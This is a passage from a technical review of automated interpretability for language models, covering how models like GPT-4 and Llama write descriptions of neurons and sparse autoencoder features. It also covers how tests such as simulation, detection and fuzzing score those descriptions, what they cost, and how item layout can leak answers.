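Sparse features should be less prone to the illusion. Every dataset has ten sentences with the highest value for a BERT neuron, even if none of them has much to do with it, but a sparse feature can be zero throughout a dataset, leaving no activating examples to misread. Random directions also do worse than trained features on fuzzing, a stricter test. When Paulo and colleagues described the features of a randomly initialised SAE, the median fuzzing score was 0.55, close to the 0.51 for random descriptions and far below the score of about 0.76 for trained SAEs.

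The similar scores on RedPajama-v2 and the Pile don't rule the illusion out. They show that features are about equally easy to describe on either corpus, but a feature could have a different description on each. A closer repeat of the BERT experiment would involve writing the description from one corpus and testing it on the other.

The corpus can also affect which features an SAE learns. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) found that SAEs trained on text unlike the model's own training data learned feature sets that varied with the random seed and generalized poorly across datasets. To avoid this, it trained SAEs on text the model generated. These SAEs were clearly more stable than those trained on instruction data, but their advantage over those trained on ordinary web text was smaller.

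### What the passages leave out

Some features depend on text that is lost when passages are cut short. Paulo and colleagues expect their 32-token passages to miss features that track longer contexts, and they leave these for future work. Tian and colleagues ran short passages through the model again without the surrounding text and kept a feature only if at least 90% of its passages still activated it. This excluded 51% of the features they evaluated in Gemma Scope SAEs with 65k features and 79% in those with a million. The rule is strict, since two failures in 15 passages exclude a feature, but the results show that short passages often lack context a feature needs.

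The relevant word may also be in the passage but not marked. For example, the TinyStories code for fighting was active on "the" but not on "quarrel". To address this, *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* showed raters both the active token and the earlier tokens that contributed most to each activation.

Activating examples also can't show where a feature fails to activate. A feature whose examples are all harmful requests may still be inactive on many harmful requests. Tian and colleagues measured this in an SAE with a million features. They had a language model write ten new texts similar to each feature's examples, then checked whether the feature was active on them. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability test, 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Poor imitations did not cause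 these failures. In a blind check, people rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for real examples.

These 82 features are only 6% of the group, but the group had already been filtered. Only 2,061 of the 10,000 sampled features had enough examples and passed the cutting test.

One cause of such gaps is feature absorption, in which a general feature such as "maths" fails to activate because a more specific one such as "algebra" activates instead. In top-k SAEs, only a fixed number of features can be active at once, and *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) points out that a small change in score can push a feature out of that set. A paraphrase may then deactivate a feature even though the meaning is the same.

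### Choosing the inactive passages

To test a description, researchers also need passages where the code is inactive. Most choose these at random, which makes the test easy. Paulo and colleagues note that most features are active on less than 0.1% of the corpus, so a random passage usually has nothing in common with the activating ones. If a feature responds to a word only in one context, random passages will rarely contain that word in another context, so the test can't show whether the context matters.

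*SAEExplainer* (2026) discusses a feature that Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, described as instructions for web development. The feature responded to the Dart programming language, and texts written to fit Neuronpedia's description did not activate it. If one passage in a thousand concerns web development, a random sample of 50 inactive passages has only a 5% chance of including any, so the broad description would usually pass a test that used such a sample. A tutorial for a different programming language would reveal the mistake.

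*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* measured how much such near misses matter. For each feature, it looked for passages where the feature was inactive but another feature with a similar decoder direction was active. It then tested how well the same descriptions distinguished activating passages from random inactive ones and from these harder ones, using AUROC, the probability that the scorer ranks a randomly chosen activating passage above a randomly chosen inactive one. Guessing gives 0.5. For 100 randomly chosen features of Gemma 2 9B, the average was 0.833 with random passages and 0.675 with the harder ones, a loss of nearly half the margin over guessing. Scores fell for all eight models tested, and still fell when the explainer and scorer swapped roles.

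Flaws in the descriptions may not fully explain this drop. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes "incoherent splitting", in which two features divide one concept without any clear boundary, such as two arbitrary sets of mathematical terms. Each feature looks coherent when a reader sees only its own examples. If a near miss for one feature comes from the other's half of the concept, even the best short description of the first feature will wrongly predict that it is active.

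## How does a language model turn the examples into a description?

For each code, the explainer gets one prompt containing instructions, a few solved examples and the activating passages, and it returns a phrase or a sentence. In the standard set-up, it can't get more passages or test sentences of its own, so the description depends heavily on the prompt's content and layout.

### GPT-4 on GPT-2's neurons

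Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach at OpenAI in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*. Bills and colleagues ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 and picked the five that activated each neuron most strongly. Atkinson and Feucht's class notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), instead give 50,000 excerpts and the top 20. The prompt to GPT-4 put each token on its own line, followed by a tab and the neuron's activation.

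This format records everything, but it turns a sentence into a column of numbers and takes about four times as many tokens as the plain text. The average prompt had 2,338 tokens, when many models could hold only about 4,096. Lee and colleagues tried four shorter formats. The simplest showed the plain excerpts, each with a list of its strongly activating tokens, and needed 959 tokens. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, it raised the average human rating from 3.49 to 4.31 out of 5. With GPT-4 the rating barely moved, from 4.37 to 4.40. (The raters were five of the paper's authors, who didn't know which format lay behind each description.)

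Most of GPT-4's descriptions scored poorly, according to OpenAI's announcement "Language models can explain neurons in language models", although more than 1,000 neurons had one that scored at least 0.8. The scores were low partly because many neurons are polysemantic. Paulo and colleagues later ran a single pipeline on both neurons and sparse features in Gemma 2 9B. Descriptions of sparse features had a median fuzzing score of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for descriptions of neurons, even when the researchers counted only the 32 most active neurons at each token.

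### The delphi prompt

Paulo and colleagues released their pipeline as an open-source library called delphi. Its prompt shows each passage whole, with double angle brackets around the active tokens and their strengths in parentheses after the passage. In one solved example, the first passage has "over the moon" marked, with strengths of 5, 6 and 9 for the three words. Two more passages have "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye" marked. The sample answer for all three is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment."

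The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, then gets 40 passages of 32 tokens for the feature in question. Its instructions are to:

- summarise the common pattern briefly, without concentrating on examples of important tokens;
- leave out passages that are uninformative;
- give one description, with no list of alternatives;
- put it on the last line after a fixed label, where a program can find it.

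These rules keep the output short and easy to process, but they also encourage mistakes. A feature with two unrelated meanings still gets one description, and the explainer may ignore the passages that don't fit it. The feature is also active in all 40 passages. In the solved example, nothing shows whether the positive sentiment matters or whether the three idioms just happened to be cheerful. Including a gloomy idiom on which the feature was inactive would show that the sentiment matters.

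### From passages to a sentence

Paulo and colleagues illustrate the process with a real feature. Its activating passages include these fragments:

- "will return to about its"
- "will contractively return"
- "and a return of responsibility"
- "want to quickly circle back"
- "were forced to retreat"

The word "return" would cover only the first three examples, so the explainer has to find a meaning that all five share. The obvious candidate is going back, but the explainer's description was broader. It named prepositions and verbs for "directional movement or change", often indicating "a return, reversal, or shift in position, state, or context".

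This description covers the idea behind all five fragments, but it would also cover "climbed" and "into", which have nothing to do with going back. It also gets the grammar wrong, because "return" is a noun in the third fragment. The word "often" makes the most informative part optional, so a reader can't tell whether the feature should be active on a movement that isn't a return. The published example is shortened, and other passages may have justified a description this broad, but only a test on new text can show whether they did.

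### What changes the quality

Paulo and colleagues varied the set-up on more than 500 features of Gemma 2 9B, although the person in the last row described only 100. The table gives median scores, with 0.5 equal to guessing:

| Explainer and prompt | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, 40 passages, strengths shown | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Same, without strengths | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Same, with chain of thought | 0.76 | 0.73 |
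| Same, 10 passages | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Same, 20 passages | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Same, 60 passages | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Llama 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A person | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The size of the explainer made the largest difference, but fuzzing scores for the 8B and 70B models differed by only 0.06. Giving the explainer more passages helped up to about 40. As with the sampling rules, scores vary far more between features than between settings.

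With chain of thought, the explainer writes out its reasoning before it answers. In delphi, it lists up to five marked words, notes what the surrounding text has in common, and then forms a hypothesis. This took much longer and did not improve the scores. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, had already gotten worse results with chain of thought in July 2024, when the extra reasoning led the explainer to irrelevant details and vaguer descriptions. The group suspected that its model's size and compression partly caused this, so the finding may not apply to models trained to reason at length.

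The tie between people and models is uncertain because human descriptions did better on a simulation test, in which the scorer must predict how strongly the feature activates at every token. Their median score was 0.36, compared with 0.30 for Claude and 0.29 for Llama 70B. People may have been more precise about which tokens activate a feature, which a test on whole passages can't detect. EleutherAI also points out that people don't always write with these scores in mind.

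### How descriptions go wrong

EleutherAI illustrates how a description can be too broad or too narrow with a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a corpus contains "stop" 1,000 times, 60 of them after "don't" and 40 after "won't". The description "the word stop" covers all 100 activations, but only 10% of its predictions are correct. "Stop after don't" is always correct but covers only 60 of the 100. The explainer is likely to write the narrow description when its examples happen to include only "don't" passages, and the broad one because its examples never include "stop" in a passage where the feature is inactive.

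Some descriptions are so broad that they exclude almost nothing. For example, delphi's explainer wrote that one feature in the first layer of Gemma 2 9B responds to proper and common nouns for "people, places, ideas, or concepts". This description scored 0.68 and 0.56 on the two tests.

Other descriptions list words when a rule would be enough. The broader "buffer" description from the previous section scored well, but it leaves out the spelling pattern that most of its words share, so a reader has to guess whether "buffet" belongs.

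The layout of the prompt can also lead the explainer to the wrong level of description. In examples published with *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, GPT-4 described one GPT-2 neuron using five prompt formats. Four of the descriptions correctly identified the letters "amy" at the end of a word. The fifth, written from passages with brackets around the active tokens, was "adjectives related to texture", perhaps because of words like "creamy". Raters gave it 2.6 and gave the others between 4.2 and 4.6.

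An ambiguous code can get a description that joins unrelated things. GPT-4 Turbo described one GPT-2 feature on Neuronpedia as parts of compound terms or proper nouns, particularly from Japanese or Asian culture, along with true-or-false settings in computer code. The description would read the same whether the feature responds to all of these or the explainer found no pattern and summarised the passages one by one. OpenAI also suggests that some units may represent concepts that people have no words for.

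Even an accurate description may fit many codes. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) analysed 722 features from two models. Researchers had labelled the features by hand, usually in three words or fewer. They used only 235 different labels and gave 101 features the label "plural nouns". Identifying one of 722 features takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits, and a label supplied 6.65 bits on average. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven features.

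Some of this overlap is harmless. The 101 features come from 18 layers, and a model may well represent plural nouns in each of them. The labels also come from a study of circuits in which grammar features were common, so labels for a random sample of features would probably overlap less. But the short labels also left out real differences. The researchers' own notes show that some of the "plural nouns" features were active in algebra and others in scientific text. McCann expects labels written by language models to overlap even more, though he doesn't test this.

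### Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia is the main public collection of these descriptions. A feature's page shows its activating passages and one or more descriptions, each labeled with the prompt and the model that produced it. Visitors can request a new description from a model of their choice. The site also hosts the demo for Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2.

The tags matter because Neuronpedia has changed its prompts several times. Its *oai_token-act-pair* is the format from Bills and colleagues with newer models added. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes a replacement modelled on a prompt Anthropic had used. The replacement shows 24 tokens around each strongest activation, the ten output tokens whose logits the feature raises most, and a separate list of the tokens that came right after the activating tokens.

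These lists help with features that are easier to recognise by what comes next. The old prompt described one feature as a mixture of locations, political words and code. The tokens it promoted were all cities, and the new description was "cities". Another feature was active just before the number 8. Under the old prompt, even Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled it "citation numbers", while the new prompt produced "say 8". OpenAI had identified the underlying problem in 2023. A neuron that is active on full stops might help predict a capital letter or help count sentences, and a description of its inputs can't distinguish the two.

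However, adding such information doesn't reliably raise average scores. EleutherAI tried it in 2024 and found no significant gain, although it improved the descriptions of some individual features. One feature was active on a mix of function words and punctuation, and the explainer described it as related to female pronouns only after being told that it promoted "her" and "she".

Lin's prompt also encourages short descriptions. It shortened one 23-word description to "sounds", which is quicker to read in a crowded diagram. McCann's results suggest a drawback, since many features could share a label that short. Lin acknowledges that the prompt may miss subtle patterns over longer passages, but had not found a case where it did.

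Later prompts give the model fewer instructions. Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* is meant for models at least as capable as Gemini 2.0 Flash and leaves more decisions to them. According to Neuronpedia's *fall update* of 2025, the site rewrote many of its Gemma Scope descriptions with a general explainer designed for reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 2026, its form for new descriptions listed Claude Haiku 4.5. Researchers who run their own pipelines also tend to use modest models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* used Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, and each model tested the descriptions the other wrote.

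### Whether stronger explainers do better

In the original work at OpenAI, scores rose slowly as the explainer became more capable, and GPT-4 still did worse than people. Paulo and colleagues found that scores improved when the explainer went from 8B to 70B parameters, but not when they switched from Llama 70B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, they had developed their prompt on Llama, and they concede that a prompt designed for Claude might have produced a difference.

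Lee and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 19 "neuron puzzles", artificial activation patterns that Bills and colleagues made by hand to match a chosen role, so the true answers were known. GPT-4's descriptions were closer to those answers in all five prompt formats, but only by 0.01 to 0.02 on a similarity scale where both models scored above 0.84. On real neurons, GPT-3.5 had the higher automatic score, averaging 0.212 with its best format, while GPT-4 averaged 0.175. However, automatic scores are an unreliable way to rank explainers this close together, because the two models described different random samples of neurons and the scorer was a version of GPT-3.5, which may have favoured GPT-3.5's wording.

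Newer models write different descriptions. GPT-4 Turbo had labelled one GPT-2 feature "words that indicate personal names or locations". Given the same prompt, GPT-5 described it as mentions of one particular basketball player and runs of repeated numerals. Neuronpedia lists both descriptions without a score. GPT-5's is much more specific, but it could reflect a few unrepresentative passages. Together with Lin's "say 8" example, the evidence favours improving the explainer's input before switching to a stronger model.

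### What the descriptions cost

The figure of $200 per million features in Paulo and colleagues' 2025 paper looks low. Forty passages of 32 tokens come to 1,280 tokens per feature, not counting any instructions or strengths. The paper's estimates for scoring imply a price of about $0.34 per million tokens for Llama 70B. At that price, the passages alone would cost more than $400 per million features.

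EleutherAI's earlier estimate is easier to check because it lists the token counts, about 963 input and 30 output tokens per feature. At prices on 30 July 2024, a million descriptions cost $160 with GPT-4o mini and $3,400 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At those rates, describing the 2.3 million *Qwen-Scope* features of Qwen3-8B would cost about $370 with GPT-4o mini or $7,800 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Token prices change quickly, so token counts are a better basis for a current budget. At $0.10 per million input tokens, for example, a 1,500-token prompt would cost $150 per million features, plus the cost of output. A reasoning model costs more because its provider normally charges for the reasoning as output. If it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before a 30-token description, the output cost is about 34 times as high.

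## How is a description scored against the code's activity?

A good description lets a reader predict where the code is active from the description alone. Most tests therefore have a scorer make these predictions and compare them with the recorded activations. The test passages should be different from those used to write the description. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* used separate articles for writing and testing descriptions, with about 500,000 tokens in each set.

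### Simulation

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced simulation in their work on GPT-2's neurons. It has four steps:

1. Give the scorer the description and a passage, without the activations.
2. Have it predict a strength for every token.
3. Repeat this for the other passages and join the predictions into one list.
4. Calculate the Pearson correlation between this list and the true activations.

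Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, spells out the formula. If aᵢ is the true activation on token i, pᵢ is the prediction, and ā and p̄ are the averages over all tokens in all passages, the score is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²]

Suppose the true values on four tokens are 0, 0, 4 and 0, and the scorer predicts 0, 4, 8 and 0. The averages are 1 and 3, so the deviations are (−1, −1, 3, −1) and (−3, 1, 5, −3). The products of the paired deviations add up to 20. The squared deviations add up to 12 for the true values and 44 for the predictions. The score is 20/√(12 × 44), or about 0.87.

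The score fell short of a perfect 1 only because the scorer predicted some activity on the second token. Its prediction of 8 on the third token was twice the true value, but correlation doesn't depend on scale, so predictions of 0, 0, 8 and 0 would have scored 1. Predicting 8 on both the second and third tokens would have lowered the score to 0.58.

The choice of passages matters more than the formula. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* gives the example of a feature that responds only to Socrates and Los Angeles and is active on about 0.01% of tokens. Ten random passages of 64 tokens would have a 94% chance of containing no activation, which would leave the correlation undefined. Most researchers therefore use a "top-and-random" set, which combines some of the strongest activating passages with random ones.

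Scoring on top-activating and random passages makes broad descriptions look better than they are. The feature described earlier is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". If all its activations have the same strength, the description "the word stop" has a correlation of about 0.32 with the feature over the whole corpus, while "stop after don't" has a correlation of 0.77. On a top-and-random set, the broad description would score close to 1, because random passages rarely contain "stop", and the narrow one would stay near 0.77. EleutherAI criticises simulation for favouring descriptions that cover every activation over those that exclude false alarms, but in this example the bias comes entirely from the sample.

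According to Atkinson and Feucht, Bills and colleagues thought the best test was to replace GPT-2's real activations with the predicted ones and measure how much its output changed. They mostly used correlation instead because it took less compute and agreed reasonably well with this test.

### How well GPT-4 did on GPT-2

Only about 0.3% of GPT-2 XL's neurons had a description that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI concedes that most of these neurons were not very interesting. Atkinson and Feucht report an average score of 0.147 on top-and-random passages in layer 10. Chen later sampled 400 neurons from the published data and found an average of 0.160. Scores fell in deeper layers, and sharply when Bills and colleagues moved from small GPT-2-style models to larger ones.

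Because many neurons are polysemantic, Bills and colleagues also searched layer 10 for directions that were easier to describe. Starting from a random direction, they repeatedly had GPT-4 describe it and simulate its activations, then adjusted the direction to raise the correlation. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, higher than about 98.5% of neurons. High scores were expected because the directions were optimised for the score, but they do show that GPT-4 could describe and simulate some directions well.

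A high score could also be useless to people if a description's wording helped GPT-4 in a way that human readers couldn't follow. Bills and colleagues checked for this and found that people preferred the higher-scoring descriptions.

### Detection

Paulo and colleagues argue that a description should work as a yes-or-no classifier, because most of the variation in a sparse feature is between zero and not zero. For example, suppose a feature is active on ten tokens out of 1,000, with a strength of 4 on five of them and 6 on the other five. Someone who predicts 5 on the active tokens and 0 everywhere else captures 96% of the variance without knowing anything about the strengths. (A quantised code has no strengths, so a yes-or-no test loses nothing.)

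In detection, the scorer receives the description and five shuffled passages, and labels each one 1 if it predicts that the passage activates the feature and 0 otherwise. One of the solved examples in the prompt uses the description "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". In the sample answer, a passage about a tight end and another about a tackle and a guard are labeled 1, but one about a defensive end is labeled 0, which gives the scorer mixed guidance on how literally to take a loose description.

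The usual score is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on activating and inactive passages. If the scorer judges 80 of 100 activating passages and 90 of 100 inactive passages correctly, the score is (0.80 + 0.90)/2 = 0.85, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The averaging matters when the two groups differ in size. Chen describes a stored test on Neuronpedia with 20 activating passages and five inactive ones. A scorer that always answered yes would be right 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5.

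Small samples also make a single score imprecise. With 100 passages of each kind, the score of 0.85 has a standard error of 0.025. With 20 of one kind and five of the other, it rises to 0.08, so a difference of 0.1 between two features could easily be due to chance.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses the scorer's confidence instead of its final answer. It calculates the AUROC from the log odds of "Yes" over "No" for up to 50 activating and 50 inactive passages. A description can therefore score well if it helps the scorer tell the passages apart, even when the scorer's cutoff between yes and no is wrong. For example, a scorer that answers yes to everything, but is more confident about every activating passage than about any inactive one, would have a balanced accuracy of 0.5 and an AUROC of 1.

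Each answer takes only a few output tokens, so researchers can test passages from the whole range of activation strengths. However, detection doesn't show whether a description identifies the right token, because a description of the general topic may be enough to recognise the passage.

### Fuzzing

In fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked by double angle brackets and decides whether every marked token fits the description. In activating passages, the marks are on tokens where the feature is active, and in the others they are on tokens where it isn't. The score is again balanced accuracy.

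The incorrect marks can be easy or hard to spot. EleutherAI's 2024 version put them on inactive tokens within activating passages, so the scorer couldn't rely on the topic. The scorer did very badly on these passages even when it judged the correctly marked ones well. In the version Chen describes, the incorrect marks are in passages where the feature is never active, which are usually unrelated to the description. Chen also shows that in some pipelines the placement of the marks gives away the answer.

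Even when the scorer reads the description, it may need very little of it. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that responds to web addresses containing query parameters. Its description scored 0.97 in fuzzing, where the scorer only had to check whether the marks were on a web address. It scored 0.19 in simulation, because the scorer had to work out which parts of the address activated the feature and the description didn't specify them.

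### When fuzzing and detection disagree

Another feature from the same layer scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is slightly worse than guessing. The explainer described the feature as verbs that link a subject to additional information, often in a formal or descriptive tone. The feature was active on the word "is" in passages such as "This is needed because Magento" and "this is technically correct syntax".

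With "is" marked, the scorer could identify it as a linking verb and accepted both passages. Without the marks, it rejected both and accepted an inactive passage that also contains a linking verb, about how preventing larger issues "is better in the long run". A high fuzzing score with a low detection score therefore suggests that the description names the right kind of token but omits the context in which the feature is active. The missing detail may be that "is" follows "this" in both published examples.

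The opposite result, a high detection score with a low fuzzing score, would suggest that the description captures the topic of the passages but not the tokens. The two scores are especially likely to disagree for common words such as "is", which appears in nearly every passage, including those where the feature is inactive.

Neither test checks how strongly the code activates. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) restores that check with a graded test. It sorts documents into bins by their highest activation, with a separate bin for inactive documents, and asks a language model to predict each document's bin from the description. The score is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and true bins, which measures how well their orders agree. It can show whether the description distinguishes strong examples from weak ones, but not which token caused the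 activation.

### Surprisal and embedding scores

The scorer can also help without answering any questions. In surprisal scoring, Paulo and colleagues measure whether the description makes a passage easier to predict. For a passage x, a description z and a base language model M, they calculate

log p_M(x | z) − log p_M(x | z̃)

where z̃ is always the same uninformative description, "Various unrelated sentences". A positive value means that the real description made the passage more likely.

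For example, suppose the description is about banking, and a passage about a bank's new branches has a log probability of −40 with this description and −43 with the uninformative one, so its value is 3. A recipe with log probabilities of −50 and −49 would have a value of −1. The final score is the AUROC of these values. If three activating passages have values of 3, 1 and 0.5, and two inactive ones have 0.8 and −1, the activating passage has the higher value in five of the six pairs, so the score is 0.83.

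The calculation covers every word in the passage, which should suit features that follow a topic. It is less suitable for features that respond to a single word. Knowing that a passage contains "The" at the start of a sentence makes one token easier to predict, but small changes in how well the other tokens are predicted can easily outweigh that gain.

Embedding scoring treats the description as a search query, and a good description should rank activating passages above inactive ones. A small embedding model converts the description and each passage into vectors. The passages are ranked by their cosine similarity to the description, and the score is the AUROC of that ranking. (This is the text-similarity test from the comparison of sampling rules.) Paulo and colleagues used a model with 400 million parameters, and one with 7 billion did not do significantly better.

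The embedding test also works best for topics. One Gemma feature was active on the word "plus", and its description mentioned logical operators, conjunctions and additional information. The description scored 0.73 in simulation, where the scorer correctly picked out "plus" in a sentence about installation costs. Its embedding score was only 0.43, because that sentence doesn't resemble a description of conjunctions.

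The reverse happened with a feature whose description mentioned words for direction, movement or progression. Most of its activating passages mentioned motion, and its embedding score was 0.74, but its simulation score was 0.04. In one passage, the scorer predicted activity on "waited" and on the wrong "to", and missed the real activation in "to close down".

### Rating specificity

For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used a rating scale in place of a prediction. They showed Claude 3 Opus a description together with text that activated the feature, and asked for a rating:

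- 0: the feature is irrelevant to the whole passage;
- 1: it is related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted text;
- 2: it is loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to the text nearby;
- 3: it cleanly identifies the activating text.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" rated about 1,000 activations for each of four features, chosen because they were easy to interpret. Strong activations matched the descriptions closely, and weaker ones less well. For example, the strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature were nearly all on references to the bridge, but some weaker ones were on references to other San Francisco landmarks.

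The ratings can therefore show at what activation strengths a description stops fitting the text, but not whether it is too broad, because the model rates only text that activates the feature. The description "famous bridges" would fit every passage about the Golden Gate Bridge, even if the feature were inactive for all other bridges. Templeton and colleagues use "sensitivity" to mean how reliably the feature activates on text that fits the description. They found this harder to measure, because it requires an unbiased sample of such text. As a basic check, they took the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the feature had the highest average activation in every example.

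Randomly chosen features also did significantly better than randomly chosen neurons, both on the specificity ratings and on a simulation test of 100 of each, with Claude 3 Opus as explainer and scorer. This comparison is better evidence about features in general than the results for the four selected features.

### What the tests cost

Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each. They also compared the scores with human ratings. The table gives their estimates, along with the Spearman correlation between each test and the ratings:

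| Test | Cost with Llama 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 | 0.69 |
| Simulation, all at once | $3,600 | $31,500 | 0.60 |
| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $219,100 | 0.60 |
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | – | – | 0.34 |
| Embedding | about $50 (small embedding model) | – | 0.32 |

Paulo and colleagues give a single correlation for simulation, so it appears in both rows. In the token-by-token version, the scorer writes out its predictions. The all-at-once version gets them in a single pass from the probabilities that the scorer assigns to tokens in the prompt. Providers of the leading closed models don't reveal those probabilities, so an outside researcher couldn't get the $31,500 price for Claude.

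Fuzzing and detection scores are similar whether Llama or Claude does the scoring, but simulation scores are higher on average with Claude. Paulo and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the cost of fuzzing on Llama with that of simulation on Claude, which widens the gap. For someone without access to the probabilities, fuzzing costs $676 and simulation costs $219,100, more than 300 times as much.

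Even the cheaper tests use far more tokens than writing the descriptions. Detection takes about 17,200 tokens per feature, while EleutherAI counted roughly 1,000 for writing a description. At the Llama price, a detection test of all 2.3 million *Qwen-Scope* features for Qwen3-8B would cost about $13,500, though a provider can cache about 70% of the input, which could reduce the bill.

Human raters cost about as much as the most expensive version of simulation. Oikarinen (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, budgeted about $2.20 for three people to check one description of a neuron in a vision model. At that rate, 100,000 descriptions would cost $220,000.

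### Agreement with people and between tests

The human ratings covered 81 descriptions and 700 passages. People used a four-point scale, from unrelated to describing the activation of the tokens, to rate how well a description fitted a passage. Paulo and colleagues averaged the ratings over at least five passages per feature.

The order of the top three tests is uncertain. With 81 descriptions, a correlation of 0.59 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.43 to 0.72, which includes the 0.69 for fuzzing. The gap between these three and the two tests that use less compute is more convincing. The rating scale may also have favoured fuzzing, since both depend on whether a description fits particular tokens. A person who rates descriptions one passage at a time may not notice that a description is too broad, so agreement with these ratings is weak evidence that a test would detect overly broad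 descriptions.

Paulo and colleagues also compared the tests on 800 descriptions. Fuzzing scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with simulation scores, while detection scores had a correlation of 0.44. Embedding and surprisal scores correlated at 0.79 with each other but at 0.28 and 0.15 with simulation. The tests fall roughly into two groups, those that depend on finding the right token and those that depend on recognising the passage, with detection closer to the second. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one test. A pair such as fuzzing and detection covers both kinds of mistake and takes little compute.

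### Whether a second run gives the same score

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* repeated the tests on about 250 features per model while changing one part of the procedure at a time. It measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value of 1 means that each feature keeps its score in every run, and a value near 0 means that one run is little help in predicting the next. The table gives the results for Pythia-160M and then Apertus-8B:

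| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random draw of activating examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

A test of a description's meaning should give similar scores when the description is reworded. Simulation and detection scores barely changed, but fuzzing scores changed a lot. In all three tests, drawing new examples from the same text reshuffled the feature rankings, so a list of the ten "most interpretable" features may depend mostly on which examples happened to be drawn.

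The averages were steadier across the four text collections. The mean detection score for Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688, although the mean simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705. The experiment used only 320,000 tokens from each collection, while Paulo and colleagues used 10 million, and larger samples might give more consistent scores for individual features. It is harder to explain why fuzzing did poorly here when it agreed closely with people in the other experiment, but the two experiments used different models, SAEs and scorers. Until someone repeats both on the same features, an average over hundreds of features is safer to rely on than any single feature's score.

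## Can a description score well without being right?

A scorer can give the right answers without relying on the description, for example when the layout of the test items reveals them. A test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages also misses most of the false alarms that a description would cause on ordinary text. Even a correct description may show only that a code tracks one particular word, and SAEs find codes like that in untrained networks.

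### Answers hidden in the layout

Chen took 1,001 of Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs, covering 500 random features of GPT-2 small, and compared the language models' answers with a rule that answers yes whenever the middle token of the passage is marked. The rule ignores both the description and the text, yet it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models averaged 0.838.

The rule works because of how Neuronpedia builds the items. Activating passages are 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, so 91.3% of them peak on the middle token. The software marks every token with at least 30% of the peak strength, which almost always includes the middle one. In inactive passages it marks random positions, but it resets the random seed before drawing them, so the same positions come up each time, and they almost never include the middle.

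Part of this result depends on marks that Chen rebuilt from the scoring code, because the stored runs don't record them. The version of that code had to be inferred. If the marks in inactive passages fell at random instead, the rule would score 0.880. An inactive passage has 3.6 marks on average, so one of them would land on the middle token of 17 about 21% of the time, and the rule would wrongly answer yes. At 0.880, the rule would beat the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, so it would no longer be clearly better than they are.

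Counting the marks works almost as well and doesn't depend on the seed. Activating passages have only 1.9 marks on average, because the software marks just their stronger tokens but counts all the active ones when it decides how many marks an inactive passage gets. Chen found similar cues elsewhere:

| Fuzzing items | What the rule checks | Rule | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | Middle token marked | 0.979 | 0.838 |
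| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | Number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B | Number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Built with current delphi code | One fixed position unmarked | 0.978 | – |

The Gemma row covers only 12 features. Chen also found that, in the delphi items, 10 of the 50 test passages for each feature had already appeared in the explainer's prompt, because delphi draws both sets with the same seed.

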